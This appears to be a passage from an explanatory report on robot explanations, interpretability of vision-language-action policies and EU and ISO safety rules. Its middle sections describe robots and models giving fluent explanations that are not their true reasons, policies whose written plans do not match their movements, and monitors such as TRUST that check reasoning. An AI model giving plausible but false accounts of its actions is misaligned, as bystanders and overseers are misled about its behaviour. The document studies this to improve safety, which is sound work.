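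Appearance made only a modest difference. The high starting level matters more for safety, because someone who thinks a robot "saw" the creases may assume that it also sees the hand beside the iron. People mentioned sensors and scanning more often for the one-armed machine, so a maker could try wording such as "my camera detected creases". Kopecka and Such measured only what people expect to hear, so their study doesn't show whether that wording would correct anyone's assumptions.

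### Helping someone repair the robot

Explanations are most clearly useful when the listener has to act on them. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested this in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* with a simulated robot that carried objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons, including a hidden object, an object too far away and a fault in its controller. Seventy non-experts first diagnosed six failures unaided, then twelve more with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

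The shortest explanation said only that the robot could not find the object. Another added the cause, that the object was hidden from view. The other two also mentioned the last step that had worked. People who heard the cause improved more at identifying the fault than people who heard only about the failed action. They also chose the right remedy more often than people who heard nothing. The fullest explanation worked best overall and was especially valuable for faults inside the robot, which people cannot see.

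The researchers then trained a small neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation. In an unfamiliar office, it produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time. In a second test, with 41 people, its explanations clearly helped them identify faults, but the improvement in choosing remedies fell just short of statistical significance. Das and colleagues conclude that the network's sentences are as effective as hand-written ones, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a difference.

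Some of the network's errors would be dangerous around a real robot. It sometimes misclassified a controller fault as an object being too far away. Anyone who believed that explanation would reach in and push the object towards a machine with a faulty controller, much as workers in Layne's records reached into jammed machines that still had power. Like the robot stuck at a door, this robot should lock its joints before anyone helps, and warn people to keep clear when it can't rule out an internal fault.

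The network is now outdated because it was trained on 60 labelled kitchen simulations and could explain only six failures, whereas language models can process unlabelled failure logs. The finding that people need to know the cause as well as the failed action should still apply, because it concerns the listener rather than the network.

Even a good explanation helps more with some failures than with others. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people filled a shelf together with a robot that explained its failures. Whether they resolved a failure depended on its type and on how much the robot explained. Their satisfaction with an explanation also depended on what the robot had told them in earlier rounds.

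*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared a robot that explained failures afterwards with one that checked its assumptions and announced problems in advance. People rated the advance explanations as more understandable and timely, and trusted the second robot more. An early announcement would also give people nearby time to step back before the robot gets stuck.

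### Leaving out what the listener knows

A full explanation can be long. Those in Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, averaged 509 characters, or about half a minute of speech. The researchers built a system that remembers what it has explained to each user and shortens later explanations accordingly. It estimates the probability that the user still remembers a fact with a standard forgetting curve:

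*P* = *e*^(−*λt*)

Here *t* is the time since the explanation and *λ* is how quickly the person forgets. If *λ* is 0.1 per week, the estimate is 90% after a week and 65% after a month. The system first writes a full explanation, then searches its memory for related facts and shortens the text if it finds any. With the best-balanced settings, it shortened explanations of familiar topics by 39% after a week and by 26% after a month. It shortened explanations of unfamiliar topics by only 3% and 4%.

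All the conversations were synthetic, so they don't show what real users remember. A real user may have heard an explanation without understanding it, or may not have been paying attention. If a robot wrongly estimates that its owner remembers to keep hands away during a restart and leaves out the reminder, someone could be injured. Makers should exempt safety warnings from this kind of shortening.

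### Asking before acting

A robot can also ask a question before it acts, when it isn't sure what the person wants. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a statistical method for deciding when to ask. Suppose someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists the possible actions and gives each a probability, and KnowNo keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person for help.

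The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a way of turning a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known error rate. Engineers first collect practice situations in which they know the correct action. For each one they calculate a score:

score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the correct action

A high score means the model gave the correct action a low probability. Suppose there are 99 practice situations and the engineers want the set of actions the robot keeps to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because 90 is 90% of 100, which is one more than the number of situations. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

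In the two-bowl kitchen, the model might give 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.10 to doing something else. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. If there were only a plastic bowl and the model gave it 0.9, the robot would go ahead without asking.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the practice ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct action passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

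The guarantee depends on the assumption about the source, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. It means that the joint probability of the practice situations and the new one is the same in any order. The assumption fails if engineers collected the practice situations in tidy laboratory kitchens and the robot works in a home with a toddler. Retraining the language model also breaks it, unless the engineers recalculate the threshold. The person must also answer the question correctly for the robot to do the right thing.

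Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over all situations. If a child is within reach in 5% of them, the robot could leave out the correct action in all of those and still meet its target, as long as it included the correct action in 95% of the others. The target is also modest for physical work, since a robot that makes 20 such decisions a day could get two wrong every day. Raising the target to 99% would reduce this to one every five days, but the robot would have to ask more questions.

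In later work, *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gave the language model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguous requests, which reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the statistical guarantee. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to robots searching a building, using conformal prediction to decide when a robot has seen enough to answer a question about it.

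KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action but not how hard the arm might hit someone on the way to the microwave. Its question is still unusually informative. "Which bowl do you mean?" means exactly that more than one action passed the threshold, and the same calculation made the robot pause. Like the safety filter's record, the question therefore always matches what the program did.

### What raises trust

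Most research on robot explanations has focused on trust. In *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues worked with a robot that had learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles with safety caps. A symbolic explanation showed the steps the robot was choosing, such as grasping, pushing and twisting, while a haptic (touch-based) explanation showed the forces on its gripper. The robot opened bottles best when it used both kinds of information, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*.

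The researchers then showed the robot to 150 people. Some saw live displays of its decisions, some read a written summary and some got no explanation. Cosmos' *How can we trust AI if we don't know what it's thinking* quotes the main question, in which participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They also had to predict its next actions. Live displays raised trust more than written summaries did. But the parts of the system that people found most convincing did not necessarily contribute most to opening the bottle.

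That robot could display its steps because it chose them from an explicit grammar of the task. A VLA may have no list of steps to display. The trust question was also about the robot's skill with bottles, so even a rating of 95 out of 100 would not mean it was safe to put a thumb near the gripper.

In a more recent experiment, people depended on the robot physically. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, had a four-legged robot guide 12 people along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model turned the robot's data into spoken comments of at most eight words, in three versions:

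| What the comments drew on | Time between comments | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 s | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | 3 s | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over a longer period and planned route | 2 s | 3.26 |

People liked to hear about an obstacle and then what the robot would do about it. The version with the most frequent comments did worst, perhaps because eight words take about three seconds to say, so each comment was due before the last one had finished. But the two blind participants did not complain of overload, and may have needed the extra detail to keep track of where they were.

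Satisfaction with the explanations correlated very strongly with trust in the robot (0.95). Both blind participants said they trusted the robot because it sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Yet in the two versions that used the planned route, the robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist. Some participants also had minor collisions with walls or support beams that the robot's object detector had missed. Young and colleagues assume that these missed obstacles affected all three versions equally. Without a collision count for each version, we can't tell whether the most trusted version was also the safest.

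### Trust that a robot has not earned

In the best-known demonstration of misplaced trust, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), the robot communicated with hardly any words. It led people one at a time to a meeting room, and guided half of them badly on the way. While each person was in the room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit that the participants did not know. All 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly minutes earlier, although they could have left the way they had come in. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't go back the way they had come.

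With a group of only thirteen people, the true share who would ignore an unreliable robot could be as high as 21%. The participants may also have reasoned that a university would not let a robot lead them into a fire, much as people in the tea experiment kept working beside a strangely moving arm. Distrust may be more common outside the laboratory. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, cite a review which found that people usually start with little trust in robots and gain it through experience. An explanation that raises trust is useful to someone who is afraid of a safe robot.

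Explanations become dangerous when they raise trust in an unsafe robot as much as in a safe one, and there is some evidence that they can. In *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (2020), every type of explanation made a robot's behaviour seem more understandable and more desirable. Stating the action had about the same effect as giving a reason for it, though combining the two worked better. People's approval of a statement like "I am moving my arm" therefore doesn't show that they have learned why the arm moved.

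Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a convincing explanation need not contain the reasons on which a model based its decision, and that user ratings cannot show whether it does. Some systems were not designed to give the true reasons. Das and colleagues describe an earlier program that learned to explain moves in the video game Frogger from explanations written by people. It produced reasons a person might plausibly give, whatever had determined the move.

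Suppose a humanoid sways left to keep its balance, and a language model generates the explanation "I moved over to give you room" for the person beside it. The person will probably like this explanation better than the truth. They may also walk closer next time, expecting the robot to make room again. Researchers have begun to test whether a policy's stated reasoning drives its actions, but a person hearing the explanation at home has no way to check.

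A truthful explanation should sometimes lower trust. If a robot explains that it stopped because it mistook a coat for a person, its owner learns that it can confuse the two and should be more careful around it. A maker that judges explanations by how much people trust the robot afterwards would count this one as a failure.

### What researchers have measured

Fourteen of these studies asked people about a robot's explanations. Four tested whether people could use them to find a fault, resolve a failure or predict the robot's behaviour. Three of these are by Das, Edmonds and Khanna, each with colleagues. In the fourth, Love, Andriella and Alenyà gave automatically generated counterfactuals to people who met a robot outside the laboratory, then asked them to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. The other ten studies relied on what people wanted, expected or felt. In *REX* (2024),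 for example, participants read short stories about robots that repaired and explained their mistakes, then rated their trust and satisfaction. In the study by Sotomi and colleagues, 73% of 30 people said that the robot's hazard detection made them feel safer, even though some of its warnings came after the robot had already acted.

None of the fourteen studies tested whether explanations changed how often people came into contact with the robot. The systems have also had little testing near people. Of the 22 that Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues reviewed, 18 had run only in simulation, and half of the 22 had no proposed method for evaluating their explanations.

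Researchers could test whether false explanations lead people to stand closer to a robot arm. They could give some participants true explanations, some fluent but false ones and some none, then measure how close each group stands. If people who hear false explanations stand closer than people who hear none, a robot that can't check its own explanations would be safer if it gave none.

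## What can be learned by looking inside a learned policy

An engineer can check whether a robot's explanation is true only by comparing it with what happened inside the network that chose the movement. Some researchers examine the numbers that pass through the network, change a few of them and watch how the motion changes. Others study policies that write out their reasoning before they move, and test whether the movement depends on the text. Sinha and colleagues call the first kind of work "nascent" in robotics. Most results of both kinds come from simulation, and the rest come mainly from single robot arms at tables.

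### Turning up "slow"

A VLA passes its inputs through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Part of each layer's output is a weighted sum:

output = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …

Each *w* is a list of numbers fixed by training, while each weight *a* depends on the current images and instruction. Because VLAs usually start out as text-producing models, engineers can calculate which words each fixed list makes more likely. In the vision-language model behind π0, the predecessor of π0.5, one list makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely.

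In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found that many lists keep such meanings after the model has learned to control a robot. They picked 10 or 20 lists whose words concern speed and held their weights constant regardless of what the camera showed. In simulation, turning up the "fast" lists made OpenVLA move its gripper 28% farther on average than turning up the "slow" ones.

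Results on a physical arm were mixed. Turning up "low" made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, and turning up "slow" led to smaller steps when moving a toy seal, but "high" and "fast" changed little. The researchers made only ten attempts per setting. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unaltered commands while the researchers recorded what the altered model would have done.

They also did not report whether the robot still finished its tasks. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, measured this in simulation with 20 "up" lists in a newer version of OpenVLA. The arm carried objects slightly lower on two tasks, and its success rate on eight others fell from 96% to 63%. At double the strength, it fell to 2%. A failing policy can also move erratically, as OpenVLA did in Kemple's experiment.

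Tcheng and Zhu had more success when they trained 256 extra numbers by trial and error. The arm then carried objects about 120 and 135 millimetres higher on the two training tasks and succeeded in 92% of attempts at them, but its success rate on the other eight tasks fell to 24%. A milder update, made with a different training method and scaled down to 60%, raised the carrying height by 32 millimetres and left the success rate on those eight tasks at 93%. Nobody knows what the extra numbers stand for, so this method changes the robot's behaviour without explaining it.

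### Measuring before correcting

A fixed push is the same size whether or not it is needed. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) first use a *linear probe* to estimate what the robot is about to do. The probe is a formula, fitted to examples, that multiplies each number in a layer by a constant and adds up the results.

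Suppose a layer had only two numbers, 5 and 4, and a probe used them to estimate that the arm would lift an object 2 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 14 centimetres. If the limit is 10 centimetres, the smallest correction is to subtract 1.6 from the first number and 0.8 from the second, which gives 2 × 3.4 + 1 × 3.2 = 10. If the estimate is already below 10, the method changes nothing. It works much like a safety filter, but it corrects numbers inside the network instead of the command to the motors.

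The researchers tried this with π0.5 on a physical arm, with 50 attempts per method at each task:

| What the robot should do | Unaltered | Reworded instruction | Method of Häon and colleagues | Probe and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a mug of coffee by its handle, not its rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

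The last two rows are semantic hazards, which are very hard to write as barrier functions, so a method that reduces them is valuable. In simulation, simply restricting the arm's commands worked well for a plain height limit.

Even with fifty correct choices out of fifty, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The researchers fitted the probes to attempts at these same tasks, so the results are weak evidence about other kitchens. The correction ensures that the probe's estimate is within the limit, but not that the arm's movement is. In 26% of attempts, the robot still took the mug by the rim, with a finger in the coffee. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety and suggest combining it with filters that do.

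### Tracing a failure to its cause

Engineers can also use a network's internal activity to investigate failures. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a policy that had learned to put a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket 5 centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor.

To find out why policies fail like this, researchers recorded the activity in two late layers of π0.5 while a physical arm did one task. They then copied that activity into the same layers while the arm was supposed to do a different task. The two tasks were stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. In 44 of 52 attempts, the arm did the recorded task instead of the requested one. This happened once in 97 control attempts, in which either random activity or none was copied in.

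The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position and either picked up whatever was there or closed its gripper on nothing. These layers seem to represent a position in space rather than a concept such as "the toy". The experiment is weaker evidence that the unaltered policy ignores the camera image, because the arm went to the object's new position when the activity was not copied in. The result gives engineers a specific fault to test for and a reason to vary object positions in the training data.

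In simulation, Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Yet a linear probe could distinguish the different kinds of instruction from the network's activity with over 99% accuracy. The information was in the network but had little effect on the movement. Finding an instruction such as "don't touch the knife" in a network's activity therefore doesn't show that the robot will follow it.

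### Policies that write out a plan

Written reasoning seems to be an easier way to look inside a policy, because anyone can read it. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) introduced embodied chain-of-thought, in which a VLA writes down a plan, the current sub-task, the next motion and relevant details of the scene before it produces an action. For training, other models added this reasoning to existing recordings of robots, and the VLA learned to produce the text and then the recorded action.

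DeepThinkVLA, a newer policy, works in a similar way. When asked to turn on a stove, it writes that the stove is on the table, that the knob needs turning and that the arm is close to it. It then produces ten actions, and after the robot carries them out, it writes a new text. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 and Galaxea's robot model G0.5 also write text before they act.

Training a policy to copy written reasoning does not force its movements to depend on that reasoning, because the policy can also work out a movement from the camera image. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a version trained only to copy reasoning lost 32.0 percentage points when they changed how the robot's actions played out, while a version without reasoning lost 31.6. They conclude that reasoning helps only if training also rewards the policy for completing the task. *Revisiting Embodied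 Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that reasoning has to be reliable and relevant to the action, and that more length or detail does not help by itself.

### When the plan and the movement disagree

A *reasoning-action mismatch* occurs when a robot writes a sound plan but makes a movement that contradicts it, or makes the right movement for the wrong reason. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give driving examples of the first kind. When they edited a cyclist into a road scene, one model wrote that it should slow down but then planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but then planned to steer without braking.

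Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model to keep its text and movements consistent. On recordings from German roads, its planned path matched its stated manoeuvre in 82.5% of cases, compared with 73.6% for a model rewarded only for accurate driving. On 66 scenes with added hazards, they report that it linked a correct response to the hazard 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo, but the counts are small, at about five scenes compared with three.

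Even if a policy's text always matched its movement, that would not show that the text causes the movement. Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy could compute its action without using the text and still generate matching text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) attributes to Song and colleagues the hypothesis that the reasoning of driving models is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". To test this for a particular model, researchers have to change the text and see whether the movement changes.

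### Editing the text

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene, so that only language tells the robot what to do. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, and made 600 attempts with each combination:

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
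|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the reasoning, so the text affects what this robot does. In one attempt, the researchers changed "stove" to "cream cheese box" in the reasoning, and the robot picked up the cream cheese. But other factors also matter. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success back to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38 points below normal. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene makes the right action less dependent on language, wrong names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

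In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected a different kind of error in the same policy. DeepThinkVLA sometimes writes that it is holding an object when it isn't. The researchers built a monitor, TRUST, that predicts from the first words of the reasoning whether it will be wrong and, if so, steers the policy towards better words. This raised the share of correct statements about the grip from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot completed hardly any more tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that DeepThinkVLA's movements depend on which object its text names, but much less on its statements about the grip.

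TRUST was more useful in simulated driving. It raised the share of correct reasoning in Alpamayo 1.5 from 75.9% to 90.0% and reduced collisions by 30% in the scenes that the model had handled worst without it.

The clearest case of a policy's written plan differing from its movements is G0.5, which produces both with the same network. In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) altered the internal activity that represents "left" and "right". G0.5 then wrote the opposite side in 88% of the plans that named one, but it switched arms in none of 35 reaches. When they instead changed the hand named in the instruction, it switched arms in 29% of reaches.

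The researchers then forced both the plan and the label that selects an arm to the other side, but the other arm reached in only 9% of cases. This share rose to 60% when they also copied in the memory that one part of the network had formed from an instruction naming the other hand. The plan and the movement apparently draw on different parts of the network. The researchers calculated these movements without running them on a robot, and a result of none out of 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. Still, someone who read "left" in G0.5's plan and stepped to the right could have stepped into the arm's path.

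### What engineers and bystanders gain

Engineers can use these tools to find the cause of a failure, as Grant and colleagues did, or to get a warning of one. TRUST's verdicts on Alpamayo's reasoning agreed with those of a larger AI model 88.9% of the time. TRUST flagged 86% of the traces that the larger model judged wrong and 10% of those it judged right. An accident investigator could use the stored reasoning to see what the policy wrote, but would need an editing test on the same policy before treating it as the reason for the movement.

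Looking inside a policy doesn't help a bystander in the moment, since they can't see the network's activity and have no time to read a plan. DeepThinkVLA takes 4.4 seconds to decide on each chunk of actions when TRUST corrects its reasoning, and in that time someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 7 metres. Probes are much faster, and the correction by Buurmeijer and colleagues adds only about 1% to π0.5's computing time. But a fast correction helps only if something triggers it. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports on more than 40 real-world trials of a navigation robot and describes an intervention that helped the robot recover by making it reason, but an operator first had to notice that it had failed.

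Neither approach limits how far or how hard a robot can move. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) develops a theory of when pushing a network's activity in one direction steadily raises or lowers a physical quantity. Its result is about the average, but a contact limit must hold even in the worst case, and the paper describes its experiments as a proof of concept. Interventions can also have unintended effects. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk's edit stopped the arm in 31% of the reaches without redirecting any, and a sudden stop can be dangerous if a robot is balancing or holding something hot.

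### What a safety argument would need

Sinha and colleagues expect the safety case for a general-purpose robot to depend heavily on tests. A monitor that reads a policy's reasoning or internal activity could contribute to that case, even though it proves nothing, if its makers know how often it misses danger. It might also catch semantic hazards, such as a robot moving a fork toward a blender, that a filter based on distances and speeds would miss.

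Suppose a robot would make 1,000 dangerous movements over some period, and it stops whenever a monitor as good as TRUST raises an alarm. If faulty reasoning preceded all 1,000, about 136 would still occur. If sound reasoning preceded half of them, the monitor would have no faulty reasoning to detect in those 500, and about 568 would still occur. The monitor's value therefore depends on how often sound reasoning precedes a dangerous movement, which none of these studies measured for a robot near people.

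A maker would also have to show that the monitor fails at different times from the other safeguards. If the camera misses a toddler, the policy's plan, a probe and a camera-based filter may all fail together. For each kind of hazard, the maker would have to edit the words or numbers the monitor reads and show that this changes how the physical robot moves. Testing one kind of hazard isn't enough, because DeepThinkVLA responds to the names of objects but hardly at all to statements about its grip. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of an internal direction can shift between models and tasks, so after retraining the policy, engineers would have to repeat these tests before relying on the monitor again.

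## What rules require makers to prove, record and explain

Makers are more likely to run tests like these if a law or a customer demands them. Laws and standards also show what evidence a society accepts before it lets a machine work near people. A law binds everyone who sells in its territory, while a standard is a technical document that makers usually follow by choice, often because doing so is the easiest way to satisfy a law or a buyer.

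The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will make explanation a legal requirement for some robots from 20 January 2027.

### "What it is going to do and why"

The duty covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Where relevant, makers must design them to respond appropriately to people through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. Operators must also be able to learn from the machine, in terms they understand, what it plans: "what it is going to do and why".

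In the regulation, an operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. That includes a technician who clears a jam, and probably an owner who tells a household robot what to do. A pedestrian who meets the robot in a corridor is an "exposed person", someone in a zone where the machine could hurt them. The duty to communicate plans does not extend to exposed persons, who get a warning at most. If neither the operator nor the control system can ensure the danger zone is empty, the machine must give a sound or light signal before it starts, and people must have time to leave. The signal helps someone standing beside a parked robot, but not someone who meets one that is already walking.

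The regulation includes the duty to explain among its ergonomic requirements, which aim to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. It sets no deadline for the explanation and requires no test of whether the stated reason is the robot's actual reason. A maker might therefore offer user ratings as evidence of compliance, although people rate a robot as more understandable even when it states its action without giving a reason.

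### Which learned parts need an outside check

For most machines, makers check their own compliance. The regulation is stricter about machine learning that performs a *safety function*, a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) lists an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects humans as examples. Makers of such systems must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess them. The European Union justifies this requirement in the regulation's preamble, partly because the systems are opaque and depend on data.

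Whether a robot's learned software needs an outside assessment depends on how the maker divides up the software. If a robot brakes when a laser scanner detects an obstacle, following a rule an engineer wrote, it has no learned safety function and the requirement does not apply. If it brakes when a neural network recognises a person, a notified body has to assess that network. If a VLA chooses every movement but a hand-written filter prevents collisions, the filter performs the safety function, so the VLA can go without an outside check even though it is by far the largest and least understood program in the robot.

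That division makes sense for collisions, but less for hazards the filter has no rule about, such as a robot offering a knife to a child. The maker's risk assessment would still have to consider this hazard, but nobody outside the company would necessarily check the assessment.

It is also unclear which networks count as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation does not define the term. Most robots' networks stop learning before the robots leave the factory. Such a network could be exempt from outside assessment because it no longer evolves, or it could need assessment because it acquired its behaviour through machine learning. The preamble exempts software that cannot learn and was programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, but a trained network does not clearly fit that description.

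Several industry associations asked for more time in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), arguing that people may interpret the new provisions differently. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, says they wanted outside assessment to begin at least 24 months after the European Commission's guide to the regulation addressed the topic. ETUC opposes this because nobody knows when the guide will be ready, and says notified bodies can be approved for this work before detailed standards exist. An amendment in July 2026 kept the requirement. In October, the guide's editors still had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. ETUC is right that an open-ended delay would remove the protection, but makers need to know whether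 a network that has stopped learning is covered.

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine has to assess its compliance again. The definition includes only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so it excludes monthly retraining that was planned from the start. The manufacturer's original risk assessment has to cover foreseen updates, but nobody can measure the failure rate of a policy that hasn't been trained yet.

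The regulation may not cover some home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under separate European rules on electrical or radio equipment. Those rules already cover washing machines with Wi-Fi, and the maker of a humanoid that does laundry might argue that the robot belongs in the same category.

### Records for the authorities

Makers of self-evolving machines must also enable a record of how software-based safety systems make decisions, with each entry kept for a year. A separate log, kept for five years, lists the versions of the safety software installed. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) criticizes the requirement for this second log as unclear and unsupported by a detailed standard.

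In the kitchen example, the one-year record would cover the filter but not the policy, because choosing the movement was not a safety function. The regulation also limits the purpose of both logs to showing a national authority, at its request, that the machine complies, so someone with a broken wrist would need another law to obtain them.

### A requirement that humanoids struggle to meet

The regulation requires a machine to be stable enough not to overturn or fall during any action involving it, and a power failure must not create a hazard. A balancing robot that falls when its battery fails beside a crawling child seems to break both rules. Its maker could appeal to a general principle in the same annex that where current technology cannot meet a requirement, the machine must come as close as possible.

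The rules on stopping are easier to satisfy. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its motors, which would make many humanoids collapse. But it may keep the motors powered for operational reasons if it monitors the stop, so a powered stop like Digit's can be legal. Emergency stops must not create additional risks, which gives makers a legal reason to test whether a robot can sit or kneel safely before it loses power.

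### How the AI Act fits in

The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, also sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. A robot's person detector could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the European Union removed most of this overlap with an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German occupational safety body, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

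The Commission has to carry over requirements that include human oversight, automatic logs and reports of serious incidents to the authorities. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. This describes the plan accurately, but EUROGIP cautions that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. For just over 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, the Machinery Regulation may apply without these additions. Incident reports would be especially useful for robots in public places, since the accident records described earlier leave out injured passers-by.

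### What the international standards cover

ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the maker of the arm and another for the integrator, the company that installs it with a tool and a task. Humanoid Liability, a website on legal responsibility for humanoid robots, notes that the new edition refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "cobots". The wording matters because the tool and the task can make a harmless arm dangerous. The integrator therefore has to assess the whole application and show that it stays within the contact limits, typically by measuring force and pressure. The risk assessment and test results go to the customer and any inspector. The standard does not require the robot to explain its actions to the person beside it.

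ISO 10218 also does not deal with robots that walk. BSI, Britain's standards body, explains that it leaves out the risks of mobility, while the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance. ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which may become unstable without power. It was a committee draft in June 2026, so national experts could still change its content. Novanta, which takes part in the work, says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should be ready around the middle of 2028. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

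Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would cover a humanoid in a warehouse but not the same model in a shopping centre. ISO refers makers of robots for other settings to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots. ISO is also working on common requirements for industrial and service robots, but these were still at the earlier working-draft stage in June 2026.

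A study group at IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, examined what is missing. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report three main gaps:

- *Classification.* There is no shared way to say what kind of humanoid a robot is, what it should be able to do and which standards apply to it.
- *Stability.* Most standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stands safely without power. The group calls this the critical bottleneck and wants measures and tests for robots that balance actively.
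- *Interaction with people.* Existing standards don't fully address physical contact, unwarranted trust or whether people feel safe. Helping an elderly person out of bed, for example, goes beyond what the collaborative standard covers.

The group suggests that ASTM, another standards organisation, should lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety limits. This division could save work, but ISO's limits would be of little use without agreed tests. If ISO set a maximum rate of falls before anyone agreed on how hard to push a robot in the test, two makers could report the same rate even though one robot was much less stable than the other.

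Standards for communication are at an earlier stage. *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* is an HRI4Humanoids survey of experts on gaze, gesture, touch, distance, sound and timing. Research on legible motion suggests that a useful standard would test whether people can predict the robot's next movement, including people who are distracted or see the robot from an awkward angle.

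### China's speed limit and test scores

China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). Five set technical requirements and the sixth describes a common simulator, in which different companies' robots can face the same scenes under the same rules. Most of the published figures concern how well the robot works:

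| What the standards measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Updates on the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 a second |
| Time to compute a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
| Time for one cycle of joint control | At most 1 millisecond, as a recommendation |
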